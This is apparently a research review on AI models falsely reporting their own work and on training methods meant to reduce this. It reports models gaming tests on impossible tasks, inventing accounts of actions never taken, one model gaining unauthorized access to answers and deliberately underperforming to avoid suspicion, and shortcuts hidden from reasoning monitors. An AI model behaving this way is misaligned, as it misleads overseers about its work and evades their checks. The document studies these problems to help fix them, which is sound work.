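Some things have improved since 2025. A Redwood Research post reports that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. It attributes this mostly to a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), because the problem usually began as the window filled up. Cheating seemed more common in Opus 4.6, but the researcher had also started giving it harder tasks.

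The quality of the work has improved as well. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65% when Epoch AI graded them on its own everyday tasks by the standards it applies to staff. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI had failed every task one Epoch researcher gave it. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the writer Ethan Mollick (2026) gave his impression, after using Fable 5.2, that its weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Neither his account nor Epoch's averages measure how a model reports its failures.

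A model that fails less often can give fewer false reports without being more honest. Suppose a model and its successor each misreport half of their failures. If the first model fails 40% of its tasks and the successor fails 10%, the share of tasks with a false report drops from 20% to 5%. A fair comparison would count false reports per failed task.

Impossible tasks come closest to showing what models do when they cannot complete a task, because no honest attempt can succeed. On such tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gamed the test about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to. Redwood Research notes that earlier models had similar rates, even though Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure. A fixed set of tasks can understate the problem in a stronger model if false reports are most common near the limit of what each model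 can do.

### Five explanations

At least five causes could produce these false reports, and more than one may contribute. Each leads to a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards on hard tasks | False reports become rarer if the developer drops the hardest training tasks and keeps the same graders |
| Graders that the model can fool | False reports concentrate on things the grader couldn't check, and become rarer once it can |
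| Role-play of a human worker | False claims appear before reinforcement learning and include some that earn no reward |
| Reasoning text withheld from later turns | False accounts appear in follow-up answers and disappear if the model can see its earlier reasoning |
| Poor assessment of its own work | Asking the model directly doesn't produce a more accurate report |

Outcome rewards better explain why a model declines to answer less often than why it falsely claims to have used a laptop, because a guess with an invented account of how it was reached receives no more reward than an admitted guess. The extra answers o3 gives on PersonQA are therefore the most natural case for this explanation.

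A grader that reads the model's write-up can directly reward a false account of what the model did. Redwood Research suspects this is the main cause of the overstated work. If a grader can spot a botched step more easily than a missing one, reinforcement learning trains the model to skip the hard step without saying so. This would explain why Opus 4.5 skipped the parts that were both difficult and hard to check.

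Role-play could lead a model to make false claims even if it was never rewarded for them. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns from text by people who really did run code on their laptops, and it may write as they do. One user noticed o3 claiming to have needed a weekend to read documents that it had read in 36 seconds. The user would have preferred the 36 seconds, so the lie could hardly have been meant to please. A commenter objected that a model would also make such claims if training had taught it to exploit another model's grading rubric, which might reward signs of effort. Transluce's comparison also suggests that role-play is not the whole explanation, since the GPT-series models learned from human text too. Role-play could still produce false claims at first, which reinforcement learning then makes more common.

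Transluce suggested that missing reasoning text could contribute to o3's made-up accounts of its work. OpenAI's reasoning models didn't keep their reasoning from one turn of a conversation to the next. If a user later asked how o3 had found a number, the model had no record of its work and might make up a plausible account. Developers could test this by asking the same follow-up questions with the earlier reasoning restored. Missing reasoning can't explain the brownie references, because o1-preview planned and wrote the links in a single turn.

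The evidence is mixed on whether models can accurately assess their own work. Opus 4.5 admitted that its work was incomplete as soon as someone asked, and the transcripts from Epoch's research task show that both models knew what the reruns would do. In these cases the model had the accurate information but left it out. Methods that train models to report their own shortcuts, such as the one in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), depend on the model having that information. But Redwood Research notes that it is hard to tell whether the model believes the excuses it gives for stopping early. A reader of its blog pointed out that recognizing a missing ability is itself an ability that current models largely lack.

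### Tests of reward-seeking

Under the first two explanations, training teaches the model what earns a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about what earns a reward. They took versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task.

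Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended mainly on what it believed the grader wanted. The results don't show that training made broken promises more common in general. The early copies also broke the promise far more than 40% of the time before they read any of the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made the models more honest simply by drawing attention to honesty.

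The models showed a similar trend in coding style, where honesty played no part. Across 14 programming tests, later versions increasingly used whatever style they believed the grader preferred. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the effect changed comparatively little during training. The models had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any preference they had read about. Neither role-play inherited from human text nor missing reasoning text easily explains this.

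In a second experiment, which is more directly relevant to graders that can be fooled, Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to game its tests. The original shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the copy by 86. Rewarding a model for fooling one kind of grader therefore made it more responsive to graders elsewhere. However, the training deliberately taught cheating, so a few flawed graders in an ordinary training run could have a much smaller effect.

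Released models and their precursors also reason about graders without any such documents. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside a scenario "metagaming", and reports that it increased across alignment tests, capability tests and games. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In their own tests of two o3 versions, the models mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39% to 42%. A monitor that looks for such motives in the reasoning text, as GPT-4o did with o1, would miss some of these cases.

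None of this evidence isolates the effect of rare successes. Højmark and colleagues compared early and late stages of one run rather than separate runs on easier and harder tasks. A model that trains longer is scored by more graders of every kind, and many tasks once beyond its reach become easy. The early and late versions were also not the o3 that OpenAI released, and later safety training may have changed the model's behavior. Some models recognize this kind of test and give the answer the testers seem to want, which would hide the effect in a stronger model.

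Anthropic found that features associated with desperation are active inside its models during impossible tasks, which is relevant to 1a3orn's suggestion that long struggles train a model to cut corners. Redwood's researcher found that Opus 4.5 sometimes behaved as if desperate to stop, although its messages sounded calm. But a model could learn to represent desperation from stories about people, before any reinforcement learning. To show that hard training tasks contribute, Anthropic would have to train copies of a model on different proportions of hard tasks and show that the features become more active, or lead to more cheating, in the copies that failed more often during training.

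### Why more transcripts would not settle the cause

All five explanations are consistent with false reports being more common on hard tasks, if only because a model that succeeds has no failure to misreport. Observers can correct for this by looking only at failed tasks. They could also compare hard tasks that a program can check with hard tasks that it can't. But these comparisons would only show where false reports appear after release. Training may have produced them on different tasks, since habits can spread from solvable tasks to hopeless ones.

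Comparing releases doesn't isolate the cause of confabulation, because developers change many things at once. Between o1-preview and o1, OpenAI could have added examples of honest refusals, replaced a grader or removed tasks that the model always failed. Any of these might explain why invented references became rarer. Difficulty and poor grading also tend to occur together, since a project that takes days is harder to complete and to grade than an arithmetic problem.

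Developers don't publish the information needed to separate these causes: how many training tasks had a pass rate near zero at each stage, which of those tasks had an exact checker, and what information the other graders had. Suppose a developer reported that its model almost always failed 30% of the training tasks, but that all of those tasks had exact checkers. If the model still claimed to have run programs that it hadn't, those tasks would be an unlikely source of the claim, and the graders on the other tasks would be a more likely one. Without this information, a transcript containing such a claim fits either cause equally well.

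## What follows for supervisors who cannot check the work

Developers can act on this worry without knowing what caused a released model's false reports, because they choose which attempts to reward during training. Their choice is limited by what they can check. Some supervisors can check both the answer and the reasoning, while others have an answer key but can't follow the reasoning. On the hardest tasks, a supervisor may also lack an answer key and have only a judge's opinion of whether the work looks right.

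### One task, three supervisors

Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts at tasks where it has a 0.1% chance (s) of reasoning soundly, and an unsound attempt has a 1% chance (g) of being right anyway. Then 100 attempts are sound, and 999 of the other 99,900 reach the right answer by luck. Suppose also that a judge of reasoning accepts 90% of sound attempts and 20% of unsound ones, whether or not the answer is right.

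| What earns the reward | Sound attempts rewarded | Unsound attempts rewarded | Sound share | Sound share if s is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 100 | 999 | 9% | 98% |
| Right answer and the judge's approval | 90 | 200 | 31% | 99.5% |
| The judge's approval alone | 90 | 19,980 | 0.45% | 66% |

The judge is equally good in both of the right-hand columns. On the easier task, two thirds of the work it approves is sound. On the hard task, fewer than one in 200 approved attempts are, because there are 999 unsound attempts for every sound one and a fifth of them get through. In terms of odds,

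odds that a rewarded attempt is sound = s ÷ (1 − s) × (chance that a sound attempt is rewarded ÷ chance that an unsound one is)

In this example, the odds that an attempt is sound start at 1 to 999. An answer key multiplies them by 100, but the judge multiplies them by only 4.5, which makes little difference when they start so low. Halving the judge's false approvals would raise the share of the last supervisor's rewarded attempts that are sound from 0.45% to 0.9%. Switching to a task on which the model reasons soundly ten times as often would raise it to 4.3%. For 90% of rewarded attempts to be sound, the judge could approve at most 1% of unsound work if the supervisor also had an answer key, and at most 0.01% if not.

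The figures in the middle row may be too optimistic. Lucky successes are often close to sound solutions, with one unchecked condition or a slip that happens not to matter, so a judge may approve them more often than unsound work in general. If the judge approves half of them, the sound share with the key falls from 31% to 15%.

A low sound share is also more harmful without the answer key, because training will lead the model to produce more of the kinds of unsound work that the judge tends to approve. If the judge's false approval rate rises from 20% to 60% as a result, the sound share drops to 0.15%.

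### A minimum pass rate

The simplest response is to withhold the reward on tasks that the model rarely solves. A developer samples a group of attempts, counts the successes and skips the update if there are too few. With an exact key, the sound share at a pass rate of p is

sound share = (p − g) ÷ (p × (1 − g))

With g at 1%, the sound share is 51% at a pass rate of 2%, 81% at 5%, 91% at 10% and 97% at 25%. Most of the gain comes by a pass rate of ten times g, and going from there to the 25% in the LessWrong proposal adds only six points. On four-option questions, where g is 25%, even a pass rate of 50% gives a sound share of only 67%. The minimum pass rate should therefore depend on how easy the answer is to guess, rather than being the same for all tasks.

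The developer also needs enough attempts to measure the pass rate. A task with a true pass rate of 2% produces at least one success in a group of eight attempts about 15% of the time, and one success in eight gives a measured pass rate of 12.5%. A minimum of 10% would then let through the successes the developer wanted to exclude. With groups of 64, this would almost never happen.

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) supplies a second reason to wait for more successes. A GRPO update in effect compares the average successful attempt with the average failed one. With k successes in a group of G, the variance of that comparison is

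Σ₁ ÷ k + Σ₀ ÷ (G − k)

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ measure how much the successful and the failed attempts vary among themselves. If they vary equally, a comparison based on one success in 64 has about 5.5 times the variance of a comparison based on six.

A minimum pass rate doesn't help a supervisor who has no answer key, because the judge makes tasks the model can't solve look solvable. No one has shown that a minimum pass rate reduces confabulation either, and a model could still learn to confabulate on solvable tasks.

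### What higher pass rates would cost

The model would lose practice on problems that contain something it can't yet do, but the training signal would remain strong. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the total positive weight in a group peaks when half the attempts succeed. At a pass rate of 25%, it is still about 87% of that peak.

That loss could be large. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that problems with low success rates contribute most of the value of GRPO training. In a further comparison, it defines problems the model gets wrong as those with accuracy below 25%. If most of the value comes from problems below that threshold, requiring a success rate of at least 25% would discard it, whereas requiring 5% or 10% would keep some of it. This fits the experiments on artificial arithmetic by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in which training on problems just past the familiar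 range produced new abilities, with answers counted as correct only when every step was right.

Training on easier problems doesn't always teach a model what harder ones require. In the simulation by Phan and colleagues, plain GRPO reached 99.1% on new easy problems but stayed at 0% on hard ones, because the hard ones required decisions that never came up in the easy ones. A developer can't rely on training with easier problems to make such hard problems solvable.

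*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between a model's relative performance and the share of problems on which all its attempts failed. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better model will fail fewer problems regardless of why it is better.

How much data a developer would give up depends on the model. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters made 64 attempts at each of 5,586 medium and hard problems from the MATH benchmark and failed every attempt on 595 of them. Excluding those 595 would remove about 11% of the set, but the model would have learned almost nothing from them under plain GRPO anyway. The greater loss would come from excluding problems solved once or twice in 64 attempts, where sound and lucky successes are hardest to tell apart. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) ties a problem's usefulness to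 how solvable it is for the current model, which is another reason to retest such problems instead of deleting them.

A low minimum therefore seems a reasonable precaution where answers are hard to guess. The case for 25% is much weaker, because it gives up more capability for a small gain in soundness.

### Easier tasks on the way to hard ones

A developer can make a hard task easier instead of waiting for it to come within the model's reach. *Max Out GRPO Signal* describes a method that shows the model the first part of a reference solution and lets it finish. The model succeeds more often when it sees more of the solution, so the developer can adjust the length shown until about half the attempts succeed. Unlike in rationalization, the model need not see the answer, and it has to produce the rest of the reasoning itself. The method requires a full reference solution for every problem,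 which only the best-equipped supervisor has.

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR, a method in which a model writes its own easier problems. The researchers started from mathematics problems that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had failed in all 128 attempts. SOAR uses two copies of this model, a teacher and a student. The teacher, which never sees the hard problems, writes questions with answers, and the student trains on these questions for a few steps. The teacher's reward is the student's improvement on a sample of the hard problems.

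Students trained on the best of these questions together with the hard problems solved more test problems than students trained on the hard problems alone. The share they solved at least once in 32 attempts was about twice as high on MATH, a gain of 9.3 percentage points, and 4.2 points higher on a second dataset, HARP. Allowing more attempts per problem when training on the hard problems alone did not close the gap. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, so writing useful exercises seems to be a separate skill.

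A model can fail a problem 128 times and still be capable of solving it. With a pass rate of 0.5%, it would fail all 128 attempts about 53% of the time. The original model solved about 8% of the supposedly unsolved problems when Sundaram and colleagues gave it 32 new attempts at each.

They also trained teachers with a more common reward, which favors questions that the student gets right about half the time. Of these teachers' questions, 55% had correct answers, compared with 33% of SOAR's best questions. But the students learned less from them, probably because the questions had become too similar. A pass rate near one half is evidently not enough to make a task useful.

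Only 33% of these exercises had correct answers. In the rest, the student earned its reward by matching a wrong answer, which is worrying if that teaches it to confabulate. Sundaram and colleagues measured only final answers, so the students' reasoning may have got worse while their scores rose. The training loops also take a lot of compute, and rewarding the teacher requires answer keys for the hard problems.

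A supervisor without an answer key can still use easier tasks if they are also easier to check. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) points out that a special case of a problem is often easier to verify than the whole. Someone who can't judge a general proof may be able to work out the case n = 3. Solving that case doesn't show that the general proof is correct, but the reward is for work someone has checked.

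### Judges that score the steps

A process reward can distinguish a sound success from a lucky one, and the rubric experiments suggest that it can reduce miracle steps. But it depends on a judge who can follow the work, and judges get worse as problems get harder. Agrawal and colleagues compared a process reward model, a network trained to score reasoning steps, with an exact checker. The network's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but much less well on olympiad problems and especially on DAPO-MATH, with many correct solutions getting low scores. When they rewarded a model directly for these scores, the scores rose but accuracy stayed flat.

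Their own method, VeriGate, relies on the exact checker whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses the step scores only if every attempt fails, and then it compares each step with the others in the group. Average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for one with 7 billion.

Comparing steps within the group keeps the model from gaining by a habit that raises every attempt's score equally, because the differences between scores stay the same. But if an impressive phrase appears in only half the attempts, those attempts still score higher than the rest. VeriGate also uses its judge on the problems where the judge is likely to be least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues trained on easier datasets than DAPO-MATH, so their gains don't show that the method would work on problems the judge can't follow.

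### Formal proof

The arithmetic in the example changes when proofs are written in a language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. If the checker rejects all unsound work, every rewarded attempt is sound, however rare success is. Rarer successes just take more computing time to find.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check into GRPO. Each problem gives some facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes a case for each of the three answers and tries to prove both the statement and its negation in Lean. The reward for the final answer applies to the whole text, while the reward for each case applies only to that case's tokens. An invalid proof can therefore lose credit even when the answer is right. Average accuracy was higher than with the strongest alternative for each model, by 1.8% on Qwen3-8B,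 6.4% on Qwen3-4B and 5.0% on Llama 3.1 8B.

An answer of "unknown" gets no proof reward, because failing to prove either side doesn't show that neither can be proved. The system rewards it using the dataset's labels instead. So the answer closest to abstention is the one Lean doesn't check, and a supervisor without labels would have no basis for rewarding it.

The translation into formal language is another weak point. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same thing as the original problem. If a mistranslation makes the statement trivial, every attempt that exploits the error will pass, and the model can learn to rely on it. Supervisors who can't follow a long proof may still be able to read the statement it proves, which is much easier. A business plan or a historical argument may have no adequate formal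 statement to read.

### Training a model to check itself

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a reliable checker for proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians graded model-written proofs of competition problems as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to list each proof's faults and predict its grade. At first they rewarded the verifier only for predicting the correct grade, so it could earn full marks on a flawed proof even if it invented the fault. This again rewards lucky successes, now in the checker, since a guess among three grades would often be right.

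They addressed this by training a second model on expert ratings of the verifier's reports to check whether the listed faults exist. Adding its score to the reward raised the reports' average quality, as scored by that same model, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately the verifier predicted grades. This is the best evidence in this area that an outcome reward can leave invented justifications in place, and that rewarding the justification as well can remove many of them.

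The model that wrote the proofs had a related fault. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They then trained it on a reward with two parts:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The self-assessment scores well only if it predicts the verifier's grade and gives real reasons. A model that submits a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately admits the failure and nothing if it claims success. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Like the calibration rewards, this rule lets a model learn from groups where every attempt fails.

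In later rounds the verifier examined each proof many times, and the second model checked the verifier's objections. In the last two rounds, these automatic grades replaced all human grading, and the researchers report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgments. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Experts confirmed those proofs. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real gaps in its own work.

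Repeated checking can help even a supervisor who has no answer key, if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge in the example read each attempt five times and all five readings had to approve, it would accept 59% of sound work and 0.03% of unsound work. The share of accepted work that is sound would rise from 0.45% to 65%. But if the same fifth of unsound attempts fools the judge every time, five readings are no better than one. Shao and colleagues started from expert grades, which teach a verifier to detect faults that experts can detect. That isn't possible in a field where nobody can grade the first thousand attempts.

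### Rewards read from inside the model

A model's internal activity may show that it is inventing a claim even when its text does not. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, tried to use this in training. It trained probes on Gemma 3 12B to find factual claims that were probably false. When a probe flagged one, the model wrote a correction or withdrew the claim. Other probes scored the result, and those scores were the reward.

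On 999 test prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Only about 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. About 35 came from corrections in the text, which kept later sentences from building on an early error, and the rest came from the corrections themselves. The 58% figure also depends on picking the best of 32 candidate corrections each time. Using the trained model without the probes would bring much less improvement.

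The probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so the trained model can't raise its score by changing its own internal activity. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy represents as true, though Goodfire found that the probes remained useful after training. The method costs roughly a ninetieth as much per correction as having another model look things up.

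The labels, however, came from Gemini 2.5 with web search. The probes make an existing check practical to use in training, which helps a supervisor who can verify some claims but not all, but they don't replace that check. If no one could assess a proof, there would be no labels to train a probe on, and a probe trained on biographies might not detect a false lemma.

### Confessions

OpenAI trains a model to follow its main answer with a confession that lists what the instructions required and where the model fell short. A second judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and get more by admitting that it cheated.

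OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those with no violation. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. If it had broken them in 10% of cases, it would have failed to confess 44%.

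*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the second judge may be harder to cheat. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so the model earns more reward by using the trick. Denying the trick afterwards might also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can easily confirm it. Confessing earns more reward than denying as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time.

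One experiment supports this. The model had to write sentences of alternating lengths, and its judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences whether or not they had that many words. The judge became worse at spotting violations during training. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation.

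The method does not help much with errors the model can't recognize. Almost all the missing confessions came from cases where the model was confused by the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. In the competition problem with the functions f and g, the model could have confessed that it wrote down the solution without deriving it. If it really believed that f(f(n)) was n², it had nothing to confess about that step. Confessions should therefore work better for invented actions and guesses the model knows it made than for false reasoning it believes. Such reasoning is likely to be common on tasks beyond the model's reach.

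A confession that reports no problems is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In one test, their model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but often did not admit that it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well.

Supervisors without an answer key can use the method, since the confession judge needs no correct labels. Denying the reward to any answer the model confesses to having guessed would at first remove lucky successes from training, but it would also penalize honesty, and the model could learn to stop confessing. OpenAI's design avoids this by not letting confessions affect the main reward, so lucky guesses are still reinforced even when the model confesses to them.

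### Penalizing what the model writes in its reasoning

Penalizing a model for writing "I'll just guess" in its reasoning, as a developer may be tempted to do, makes the reward for an admitted guess lower than the reward for a false derivation of the same answer. A reward based only on the outcome would score the two equally.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) measures this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the reasoning text. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

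If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone reading the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without pressure on the text, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, though there was only one small run of each kind. An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, found that including a monitor of the reasoning text in the reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents when the optimization is light, so some pressure may be tolerable.

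This complicates process rewards too, because scoring reasoning text gives the model a reason to write for the judge. Supervisors can reduce this incentive by leaving the working notes unscored and grading a separate write-up, such as a finished proof. Unscored notes may still be dishonest. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favor motivated reasoning even when the reward never evaluates it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) expects reasoning text to become less useful for monitoring as models grow, partly because they can do more without writing anything down.

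Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model's reasoning for being informative about its output, without using a monitor or labels. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward addresses reasoning that has little to do with the answer, but not unsound reasoning, because a false derivation that ends in 40 is perfectly informative about an answer of 40.
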